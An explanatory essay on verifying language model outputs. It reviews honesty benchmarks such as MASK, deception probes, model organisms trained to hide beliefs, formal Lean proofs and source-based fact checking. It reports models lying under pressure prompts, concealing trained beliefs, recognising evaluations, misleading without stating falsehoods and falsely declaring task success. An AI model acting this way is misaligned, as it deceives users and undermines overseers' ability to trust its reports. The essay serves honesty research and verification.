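# Verifying language model outputs when honesty cannot be reliably measured

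## Why can a model's honesty not be measured well enough to rely on?

A language model is honest when what it says matches what it believes or has on record, whether or not the belief is true. It is accurate when what it says matches the facts. Suppose an agent (a language model that acts through tools, such as reading files, over many steps) goes through a company's supplier contracts and reports which of them renew automatically. If it misreads a clause and reports the misreading, the report is honest but wrong, whereas reading the clause correctly and reporting the opposite would be dishonest. Anyone relying on the report sees the same wrong entry in both cases. To tell them apart, a tester has to find out what the model believed, and nobody can yet look that up directly.

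### Comparing a model with itself

One way round the problem is to get the belief out of the model at a moment when it has no reason to say anything else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test of some 1,500 examples on this idea. (MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge.) Each example starts from a "pressure prompt" that a human writer composed, a situation in which a false answer would serve somebody, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. From that prompt the researchers automatically generated a proposition with a single blank, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, along with the correct value, 11.4%, and neutral questions about it. The test runs like this:

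1. The testers ask the model about the proposition three times under neutral prompts. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions, whose answers ought to fit the first three. If everything agrees, they record the answer as the model's belief, B. If not, they record that it has no belief on the matter.
2. They give the model the pressure prompt and keep its reply as the statement, S.
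3. An LLM judge (a language model whose job is to assess another model's output) reads the replies and extracts the value each one commits to. "Some people say" commits to nothing.
4. A program compares S with B. A match is honest, a mismatch is a lie, and a reply under pressure that commits to nothing is evasive. The program also compares B with the correct value, which gives a separate accuracy score.

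The honesty score is 1 − P(Lie), where P(Lie) is the share of all examples on which the model lied. Only lies lower the score, so a model that evaded every pressure prompt would get a perfect score without making one honest statement.

In the published table, P(Lie) ranges from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%, and no model was openly honest on more than 46% of the examples. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are now more useful for illustrating the method than for judging any product. To check the labels, Ren and colleagues gave GPT-4o a follow-up prompt meant to take it out of its role and asked it whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with the labels 83.6% of the time.

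Better models may not be more honest. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models with more compute knew more, but under pressure they contradicted what they knew more often. Part of the decline in honesty could come from the scoring rule. MASK counts a model as lying only if it contradicts a belief it holds consistently, and larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so they have more opportunities to be scored as lying.

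More recent evidence does not show the same pattern. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) elicited lies from open-weight models in 12 settings, some of them taken from MASK. Larger models generally lied less. Qwen3-235B, for example, lied in 20.1% of cases, against 23.8% for the smaller Qwen3-80B. There were exceptions, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which lied in 41.7% of cases, against 25.6% for GPT-OSS-20B. Whether honesty improves with size remains an open question, and the answer seems to depend on who trained the model and how.

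Ren and colleagues deliberately limited MASK to explicit falsehoods, leaving out omissions, because a program can compare an explicit falsehood with a stated belief. If the contract agent finds forty contracts that renew automatically but lists only thirty-nine, every entry is true and no statement contradicts a belief, but the company still misses a cancellation deadline.

One of MASK's six types of prompt is close to the agent's situation. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), in its summary of the benchmark, describes a system prompt that privately gives the model specific facts and encourages it to tell the user something different. The testers skip the belief questions for this type because the model already has the facts in front of it. This makes the case much easier to judge, since anyone who has the document containing those facts can compare the model's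 statement with it.

### Scoring restraint instead of belief

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measure honesty without reference to the model's beliefs. Their Epistemic Honesty Quotient is based on 3,000 questions that a model should be unable, or barely able, to answer. The questions concern entities that the researchers made up, events after the model's training data ends, facts so obscure that the model has probably not retained them, or values missing from a document that the model has just received. Each reply is labeled as an abstention, a hedged answer, an unqualified right answer, or an unqualified wrong answer.

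Three sub-scores follow. With n valid replies,

EHQ₁ = (abstained + hedged) / n

EHQ₂ = 1 − (unqualified and wrong) / n

Suppose that out of 100 questions a model declines 50, hedges on 10, and answers 40 without hedging, 5 of them correctly and 35 wrongly. EHQ₁ is then 0.60 and EHQ₂ is 0.65. By construction, the two scores always differ by the share of all replies that are unhedged and correct, here 0.05, so they are less independent than they might appear in a table of results. EHQ₃ covers only the unhedged answers. The testers ask the model in a separate turn how confident it is, from 0 to 100, and compare that with whether it was right.

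Across 14 models, the combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. All of them did almost perfectly when the answer was stated plainly in a document, so poor reading does not explain the spread. If the contract agent uses a low-scoring model, it is more likely to supply a notice period for a contract that has none.

However, because the quotient leaves out what the model believes, it measures whether a model admits ignorance, which is worth measuring but differs from honesty in MASK's sense. The questions are ones the model is supposed to be ignorant about, so it rarely knows an answer and states a different one. A model that flatly states something false loses points even if it believed the statement. An engineer choosing the more honest of two models could easily choose differently depending on which score they used.

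### Whether the score measures honesty

A test has construct validity when its score is evidence about the quality it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which, like honesty, nobody can measure directly. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Measurement is often careless across the field, and honesty is unusually hard to measure.

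Developers' own honesty scores have also confused accuracy with honesty. Ren and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2023 model card for its Claude models, in which the honesty evaluations tested whether a model gave accurate and factual information. A developer can raise such a score by training the model on more facts, even if the model still says things it does not believe just as often. The same confusion surrounds TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions. Larger models at first did worse on it because they repeated the misconceptions more closely. Still larger models then did better, but neither change is evidence about whether the models were lying.

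When a developer chooses the questions, runs the model and grades the replies, an outsider can object to the definition of honesty but has little basis for disputing the score. As a modest safeguard, MASK keeps 500 examples private. A model whose developer had trained it on the 1,000 public examples should do noticeably worse on the private set.

Even with the right definition, B has to be inferred. Ren and colleagues define a belief as the answer that a model gives consistently when it isn't pressured to say otherwise. This is reasonable, but it describes behaviour under one kind of prompt, and the model may be in a different state under another. Hopkins and colleagues followed much the same procedure, comparing a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure. They then had GPT-5 review the candidate lies with the full ground truth (the answers that the researchers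 treat as correct). About a quarter of the labels changed overall, and 46% changed in one of the sycophancy settings.

The researchers offer some explanations for their difficulties, and two of them apply well beyond their own data. One is that role-play may change what a model believes for as long as the role lasts. In one example, the model plays a media officer at a drug company. Its instructions indicate that a recall may involve contamination, but it tells a customer that a packaging defect caused the recall. The model may be lying, or it may represent the whole exchange as a part it is playing. The other explanation is that a model may have no access to its own reasons. In a second setting, the researchers put a star next to the correct option in a few sample questions, then starred a wrong option in the real one. The model chose the starred option and justified it with an argument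 from the subject matter. If the process that wrote the justification had no information about the star, the model gave a false account of its choice without concealing anything.

The statement S can also be mislabelled, because a judge has to interpret it. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic pipeline's in 86.4% of cases, so perhaps one label in seven is doubtful. Random errors mostly add noise, but a judge that consistently scores the wrong thing is worse. Rodrigues (2026) gives a first-hand account of such a judge in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*.

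Rodrigues studied teams of three agents planning a trip, in which one agent's instructions contained a wrong destination. When every agent could read everything its teammates wrote, the rate of hallucination (false content) rose from 0.289 to 0.554. An earlier write-up treated this as contamination, in which one agent's error had spread to the others. But the judge had instructions to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so it flagged a planner even for writing that the booking record lists Lisbon while the task says Barcelona.

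For the re-score, three judges from three vendors went through 1,832 saved outputs and separated the values an agent asserted as its own from those it attributed to someone else. The old score counted both kinds of error, so any set-up in which agents quote each other more will look worse even if no agent adopts a mistake. Sharing messages changed asserted errors by −0.02, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Of 50 outputs by teammates who had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source and none asserted it. Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim. The exact split is somewhat uncertain because the new labels also come from language models, no human has validated them yet, and all the outputs come from one experimental system.

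The same judge could also penalize the contract agent for the most useful line in its report. That line says that the cover sheet gives an end date in March but clause 14 provides for renewal, so it contains a false value, the March end date.

### How a test can produce the lie

The test's set-up also affects the answers that researchers interpret. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, kept the model fixed and changed the test.

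The test is a text-adventure game in which a model (GLM-5.2) explores a set of sites on a limited budget and can stop at any time by declaring the status of its quest. The game software tracks the actual status. Completing the quest ends the game automatically, so any declaration of "complete" is false, and Bronder can identify it as false without a judge.

In the first series, the model playing the game could give two verdicts, "complete" and "unreachable". Over 40 runs on four game worlds, it chose "complete" 22 times and "unreachable" 16 times, and it ran out of budget twice. Bronder then added a third verdict, "incomplete", and repeated the 40 runs on the same worlds. This time 28 runs ended in "incomplete" and 7 in "complete", so false claims of success fell by two thirds. The two series ran at different times, and changes on the provider's side may have contributed to the drop. The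 results also don't show whether "incomplete" was a considered verdict or just the safe option.

In a second, even smaller change, Bronder added one sentence to the opening text explaining that only a certain move completes the quest and that declaring it complete achieves nothing. On matched worlds, false verdicts fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58. This was partly because far fewer games reached a verdict (10 instead of 43), but none of those 10 verdicts was false. A researcher who had run only the version without the sentence would have reported that the model makes false claims about its own success in almost a third of games. It is hard to say what that result would have measured, because a model that misunderstands what counts as winning is mistaken, and the fault lies partly with the person who left out the rule.

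Repeating the same test could change the result. Bronder ran one fixed configuration ten times on each of four worlds, and in three of the worlds no outcome occurred in eight or more of the ten runs. The games were also sometimes recorded incorrectly. In one game, the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the model that translated its messages into game moves logged this as a declaration of completion with confidence 0.75.

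Bronder's remedy is to check the measurement before drawing conclusions about the model. Bronder wrote down the decision rules before reading the results, carried some identical game worlds from one series to the next to reveal drift, and reported the spread over repeated runs. Bronder also went back to the raw transcript whenever a verdict was surprising and had a model from another family recount the headline figures. This work covers one model in one game, and Bronder does not claim that effects of this size occur elsewhere. But anyone who publishes an honesty score from a single prompt wording and a single run now has to explain why these effects are absent. MASK scores also change with the wording. Placing a plain instruction to be honest before the other prompts raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2%.

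A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Bronder cites work by Needham and colleagues from 2025 in which models distinguished evaluations from other contexts better than chance. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by having people write the pressure prompts by hand and avoid names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe", because a prompt full of placeholders looks like an exercise in which nobody will be deceived. A model that recognises an honesty test may behave better than it would with a customer, or it may treat the scenario as fiction and go along with a falsehood it would not tell a real person. Above-chance recognition does not establish that either happens on MASK, or show how to correct the score.

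### Lie detectors

Examining a model's internal workings might settle what it believes if questioning it cannot. Most lie detectors are probes, which are small classifiers that compute a score for lying from the model's activations (the numbers inside the network while it processes text). Others use the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it replies).

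*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared four lie detectors. The first was a judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole transcript, including the chain of thought, and rated its suspicion from 0 to 10, with 8 or higher counted as a lie. The second, the Apollo probe, was trained on true and false statements under honest and deceptive instructions. The third was a new probe, Did-You-Lie, which used the model's activations as it answered yes or no to whether it had lied in its last message. The fourth method asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspect statement and looked for a pattern in the answer probabilities.

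They first told 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that the models had answered correctly under neutral prompts. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and detector performance of 0.41 to 0.71. If lies in deployment resembled these, the outlook for detecting them would be rather good.

But a model that lies on instruction is a poor substitute for one that has learned in training to hide something. To study the second kind, researchers use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a fault. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may just have learned to produce the words, and in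 either case it isn't lying. Earlier results, both encouraging and discouraging, therefore rely on doubtful labels of which statements are lies.

So the researchers trained 13 model organisms of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. For each organism, they described a secret behaviour in a system prompt and collected the model's replies to about 2,000 questions. They then mixed in ordinary trivia and trained the model on the replies without the system prompt. One organism was trained to believe that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when asked directly whether the user is male or female, it replies that it has no information. During training, the researchers threw out every reply whose chain of thought lacked a clear sign of the hidden belief. They later tested some of the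 organisms on new kinds of question. Among those with a belief about the user's gender, the better ones acted on it in 78% of these questions.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest outputs that it lets through. Guessing gives 0.50. The medians for the three detectors that do not use the chain of thought were:

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to hide a belief |
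|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Two of the three methods performed at or near chance. When Cooney and colleagues created the gender secret with a system prompt instead of training, Apollo and the unrelated questions still did badly, but Did-You-Lie recovered to 0.85. Training therefore seems to have lowered Did-You-Lie's score, while the other two had trouble with this kind of lie whether it came from training or a prompt.

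The chain-of-thought judge reached 0.82 on the trained models, the figure most likely to be quoted without its caveat. The judge read the chain of thought, and the researchers had selected replies in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief, since they had no better way to establish that the belief existed. The test therefore excluded any model that hid something without writing about it, which is the kind of model one would worry about. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this. They also point out that the problem is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that somebody can detect somehow.

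Other studies find the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar lies. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On clean data, the probes scored at least 0.998. When the models answered in eight different styles, including those of a pirate, Shakespeare and a robot, the probes for the largest model fell to chance.

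Kumar fixed this by adding four of the styles to the training data, after which the new probes averaged about 0.98 on the other four. The collapse therefore came from narrow training data and is not evidence against probes in general. Another problem in the same paper is harder to fix. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model was told to lie but answered correctly anyway, and the probes scored these examples as high as the ones where it did lie. The probes may be detecting an intention to deceive, or only the presence of an instruction to deceive, which nobody gives in deployment.

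Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned whole models as detectors and had the same result. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, hardly better than simply asking the model. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 when asked a plain question, with no special training. This is the most encouraging result in this literature, but it is subject to all the same uncertainty about which examples were lies.

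A model can also deceive without lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and a misleading one that is not false. For example, a misleading answer to what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. Berger trained probes on true and false statements for three small models and tested them on all three kinds of answer. The Llama probe flagged 84% of the lies and 54% of the misleading answers, and the Gemma probe flagged 84% and 47%. Training on short dialogues instead of bare sentences raised the figures for misleading answers to 74% and 64%, and reduced false alarms on honest ones. Better training data can therefore help probes catch more misleading answers, at least for small models and answers that Berger wrote in advance.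 But if a model leaves something out altogether, as with the fortieth contract, this kind of probe has no sentence to score.

### What a flag is worth when lies are rare

Suppose all these difficulties were solved and a detector in daily use correctly classified 82% of lies and 82% of honest outputs. (The 0.82 above is an average of the two rates, so treating them as equal is an assumption.) If 1% of 10,000 outputs are lies, the detector flags 82 of the 100 lies. It also flags 18% of the 9,900 honest outputs, which is 1,782. About 4% of the flagged outputs are therefore lies.

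In general, if p is the share of lies, d the detection rate (the share of lies that the detector flags) and f the false alarm rate (the share of honest outputs that it flags), then

share of flags that are lies = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

When p is small, the share of flags that are genuine depends mostly on f. For half of the flags to be genuine in this example, with d still at 82%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 18% to about 0.8%. A detector's performance at such low false alarm rates therefore matters more than its average performance. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by agents under pressure, reports results for a probe with an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. At a false alarm rate of 2% on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

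| Detector, with 100 lies in 10,000 outputs | Lies flagged | Honest outputs flagged | Share of flags that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 82% of both kinds | 82 | 1,782 | 4% |
| Flags 66% of lies, 2% of honest outputs | 66 | 198 | 25% |
| *AgentDecept* probe at 2% false alarms | 57 | 198 | 22% |
| *AgentDecept* probe at 1% false alarms | 19 | 99 | 16% |

The first two rows have the same balanced accuracy, 0.82, but very different consequences for whoever reads the flags. The last two rows treat a false alarm rate per turn as if it were per output, which makes the probe look better than it is if an output takes many turns. In every row, most of the flags are false and between 18 and 81 of the 100 lies go unflagged.

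This arithmetic matters less to an auditor, who does not need a verdict from the detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope for lie detectors from a weak one. The strong hope is that detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes, for instance that, with a probability of at least 95%, it does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider this well out of reach. The weak hope is that a detector can be one of several tools for examining a model for bad behaviour, where even a faint signal is useful. In the first row, the 1,864 flagged outputs contain 82 lies, while the same number of outputs picked at random would contain about 19. That is a large gain for an auditor who has another way to examine each case. For this purpose, it also matters little whether the detector responds to lying or to something that tends to accompany misbehaviour.

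This seems right, but it does little to help the engineer with the contract report. An auditor who wants to know whether a model ever lies can follow up a few good leads, whereas the engineer wants to know about contract 17 today and can conclude very little about that one entry from a flag or its absence. Both of them need that other way to examine the case. The weak hope also depends on real lies resembling the test lies to some degree, and Cooney and colleagues did not train any model to evade their detectors.

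In July 2026, 19 teams entered results in an open lie-detection contest. A team from the research group EleutherAI led for most of the month, until another team overtook it on the last day. EleutherAI's main method hides the suspect reply while a small trusted model answers the question from its own knowledge. The trusted model then breaks the reply into separate factual claims and decides whether any of them is false or misleading. This reached an average AUROC of 0.926 without access to the suspect model's activations, and 0.945 with some signals from inside that model. The team wonders how far this is lie detection. The method amounts to fact-checking, which catches a lie when the lie is false and the judge knows the truth. That works for trivia, but no judge has the renewal terms of a particular supplier contract in memory, so it would have to read the contract to check that entry.

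## Which claims can be checked against something outside the model?

Suppose the contract agent reports that the company has until 30 January to give notice to its paper supplier. Anyone can check this by finding the end date and notice period in the contract and counting back the days. They will get the same result whether the agent lied, misread a clause or was playing a part. The advantage of checking against something outside the model is that nobody has to work out what the model believed, because the check compares what it said with the facts, or at least with a document that records them. The check won't explain why an entry is wrong, but the company doesn't need the explanation to meet the deadline.

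An outside check is independent of the model only in the parts that the model did not supply. If an agent quotes a contract clause and a colleague confirms that the clause provides for renewal, the agent has still chosen the evidence, and the check can miss a bad choice, whether or not it was deliberate. A model has the same kind of influence when it writes the tests for its own code or the formal statement that its own proof has to establish. Many failures of outside checks come from this influence.

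Passing some checks is also stronger evidence than passing others. A formal proof holds for every case its statement covers. Running a program tests only the inputs tried, and looking up a source confirms only that the claim appears there.

### Formal proof

Checking an ordinary written proof takes an expert, and models easily produce proofs that look plausible. In early 2026, 11 mathematicians posed ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, and two held up under expert review. Models have improved a great deal since then, but readers still can't judge a proof by how confidently it is written.

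With a proof assistant, a reviewer can skip most of the reading. All the cases below use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone states the theorem in Lean and then writes a proof. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, rejects the proof unless every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the theorems already proved. The keyword "sorry" can stand in for a missing step, so a reviewer also checks that no "sorry" is left and that nobody has added an axiom. If the proof passes these checks, the theorem as written in Lean is about as certain as anything gets, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

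The theorem as written in Lean may still differ from the one in the paper. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula copied symbol by symbol can change meaning. A statement can also have assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel will accept a valid proof of a theorem that applies to no cases. People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and check that they match the paper.

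Mistakes in this translation are common. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system of agents that turns whole research papers into Lean. Every project it generated compiled without a "sorry", but experts who compared 494 items with the source papers found 21 unfaithful. People also make these mistakes, even when their work is reviewed. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems by hand, reviewed the translations, and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search them for errors. The models found mistakes in 11. The same paper reports that FormalConjectures, a repository of 3,604 formalised statements, had merged 511 fixes for mistranslation by early October 2026, about one for every seven statements. These rates are not comparable because they depend on how thorough each search for errors was.

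There is at least much less to read. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of review, describes a project on Brownian motion (the mathematics of random drift) whose main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results. A selection tool picks 14 of them for a person to compare with the intended mathematics. If the tool picks the right 14, the kernel has saved the reader most of the work. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) argues that this comparison becomes the bottleneck as compilable Lean becomes easier to produce. That paper's auditing tool reports separately on whether the Lean statement matches the one in the source paper and whether its proof is complete, because progress reports usually combine the two.

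### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing mathematics problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with Lean proofs containing no "sorry", the placeholder for an unproved step. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that experts still objected to the academic rigour of the work, which Lean's kernel does not check.

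On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), citing OpenAI's notes on the collection, reports that only about 42% of the main results had Lean formalisations. OpenAI warned that some of the results without formalisations might contain errors.

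One day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. OpenAI says an internal audit found the sign error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A complete Lean proof of the same argument could not have contained the error, because the kernel would have rejected the step. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

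At the end of November, Infobae still put the number of withdrawals at three out of 722. That is weak evidence that the other manuscripts are correct, because there is little sign that people have read them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him and one had a Lean verification. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he is concerned about the majority that have not been formalised.

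Other OpenAI work supports that expectation. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checking tool that runs on frontier models. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed progress on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. Such mistakes matter more to a reader who wants to reuse an intermediate lemma than to one who only wants to know whether the main theorem is true.

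*What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the families and labelled 19 as having a formalised main result. The labels were based on the repository's contents or statements in the text, and do not imply that anyone had compiled the files. In one family of nine manuscripts, the Lean files covered supporting lemmas from four of them. Some families depend on other OpenAI manuscripts, so an error can spread from one to the next, as it did with the three withdrawals.

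*LeanReviewBench* points to a condition missing from the Lean version of the manuscript HyperbolicObstruction. The paper requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape made of points, edges and triangles), but the Lean version omits this requirement, as OpenAI's own documentation acknowledges. How much such an omission matters depends on whether the condition is an assumption or part of the conclusion, though the kernel accepts the proof in either case. If it is an assumption, the theorem without it is more general and implies the original. If it is part of the conclusion, so that the paper claims a two-dimensional example exists and the Lean version states only that an example exists, the formal proof establishes less than the paper claims.

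In September OpenAI announced its best-known proof, a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, together with a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation, the automatic translation of mathematics into a formal language. In the easier task, someone has already translated the theorem correctly, and the machine starts from the written argument and has to find any Lean proof of the theorem. In the harder task, the machine has to translate every definition, statement and proof faithfully. Because the machine may repair or replace the written argument in the easier task, success there gives no assurance about that argument.

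This probably doesn't invalidate the theorem. Hansen himself thinks that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Once people agree that the formal statement is right, readers can rely on the formal version to know whether the result is true, but they still have to check the paper if they want to learn the method from it.

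Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which faithful translation requires, is harder than the Halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No algorithm can therefore do it for every text. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often a translator fails on real papers. The audits of finished translations are better evidence of the failure rate, and they suggest that errors are frequent enough to require a reader but not so frequent that the reading isn't worthwhile.

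### Running and recalculating

Most work has no formal statement to prove, but much of it can be run. A type check confirms, before a program starts, that a function expecting a date will get one. A test gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected one. Recalculation repeats arithmetic by independent means.

Suppose the contract agent writes a program that computes notice deadlines. For a contract that ends on 31 March 2027 with 60 days' notice, the right answer is 30 January. A program that wrongly subtracts two calendar months returns 31 January, and a test on this contract catches the error. But if the only test uses a contract ending on 1 March 2028, the faulty program passes, because January and February together have 60 days in that leap year. Tests can also be too strict. A test that expects the text "30 January 2027" fails a correct program that returns "2027-01-30".

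These faults matter more when people treat the tests as ground truth and use them to score a model. Let s be the share of a model's solutions that are really correct, r the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and w the share of wrong solutions that they pass. Then

measured score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)w

If 80% of a model's solutions are correct (s), and the tests reject 10% of correct solutions (r) and accept 20% of wrong ones (w), the measured score is 76%. This is close to the true 80% because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. Of the 24 failures in every 100 solutions, 8 are correct solutions that the tests rejected. With the same tests, a better model that gets 95% right scores 86.5%, and about 70% of its failures are correct solutions. As models improve, bad tests cause a larger share of the remaining failures, so a benchmark that once separated weak models from strong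 ones can end up measuring the defects in its own tests.

*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) reports a pilot in which the same panel of model reviewers had a false alarm rate about 40 percentage points higher on one collection of programming problems than on another. Faulty reference solutions are probably part of the reason. The collection counts them as correct by definition, so a reviewer's report of a real bug in one is scored as a false alarm. The prompts may also have suited one collection better than the other. The pilot had only 100 problems and a single human rater, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

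Recalculation depends less on anyone's answer key. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, built a checker that follows a model's mathematical working as the model writes it:

1. A program picks out each completed equation and skips definitions and conditions to be solved, which are not claims that two things are equal.
2. A computer algebra system works out both sides, trying several values for any unknowns.
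3. If the sides agree, or the system cannot evaluate them in time, the model carries on undisturbed.
4. If they disagree, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty line and adds a short note giving the two conflicting values. The model then has to find its own repair.

Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. On 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, with five attempts at each, accuracy with the check rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for the small Qwen3-4B. The gains came from answers with at least one failed equation, and accuracy on the others did not measurably change. The check does not depend on the model or its honesty, so a developer can add it to a new model without training anything.

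The checker catches only some errors. Without its help, Qwen3-4B got 76.6% of its answers wrong, but the checker would have flagged something in only about 22% of all the model's answers. Even if every flagged answer was wrong, at least 54 of every 100 answers were wrong and unflagged. Elimelech and colleagues write that the checker misses misread questions, unsuitable strategies, and correct calculations from mistaken premises. The contract agent can easily make the last of these mistakes. If it takes the end date from an out-of-date cover sheet and subtracts 60 days correctly, the recalculation will match its answer.

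### Checking a paragraph against its sources

Only a source can settle where that end date came from. Suppose the agent writes:

> The agreement with Harlow Paper ends on 31 March 2027. It renews for a year unless the company gives 60 days' notice, so notice is due by 30 January. Such terms are standard in the trade.

A fact-checker, whether a person or a program, can take the paragraph through four steps.

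1. **Split it into claims.** There are five: the end date, the renewal, the notice period, the deadline and the remark about the trade. "It" has to become "the Harlow Paper agreement", and the condition introduced by "unless" has to stay with the renewal. Cut loose from its condition, the claim that the agreement renews for a year is false whenever the company gives notice.
2. **Find evidence for each claim.** The cover sheet gives the end date, and clause 14 gives the renewal and the notice period. An amendment in a separate file may change any of them, and a search that stops at the first match will miss it.
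3. **Decide what the evidence does.** It can support a claim, contradict it or be silent. Here the file supports the first three claims, the deadline follows from them by arithmetic, and nothing in the file bears on the trade.
4. **Report the result for each claim, with the passage.** A single "verified" on the whole paragraph would cover the remark about the trade as well. A single "failed" would throw out four good claims.

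Small error rates in these steps add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that splitting the text into claims, finding the relevant passages and deciding whether they support a claim each succeed 95% of the time and fail independently. All three steps then succeed for about 86% of claims (0.95³), and a paragraph of five claims gets through without a mistake only about 46% of the time. Missing a supporting passage usually makes the source appear not to address the claim, so someone checks again. Missing an amendment is worse, because the outdated text really does support the false claim and nobody checks again.

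A model's memory can be unreliable when facts change, even public ones. Asking a model whether each claim is true, as EleutherAI's team did in the lie-detection contest, therefore may not replace a search. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight small open models a set of invented facts, then continued the training with a new answer in place of each old one. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to confirm a candidate answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The training text did not state that the old answer had stopped being true, and real updates rarely do either.

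A current document solves that problem only if the checker has it. A folder that holds both the original contract and its amendment can cause the same problem in a search that training caused in those models, because a page supports each of the two end dates.

### What a citation has to get right

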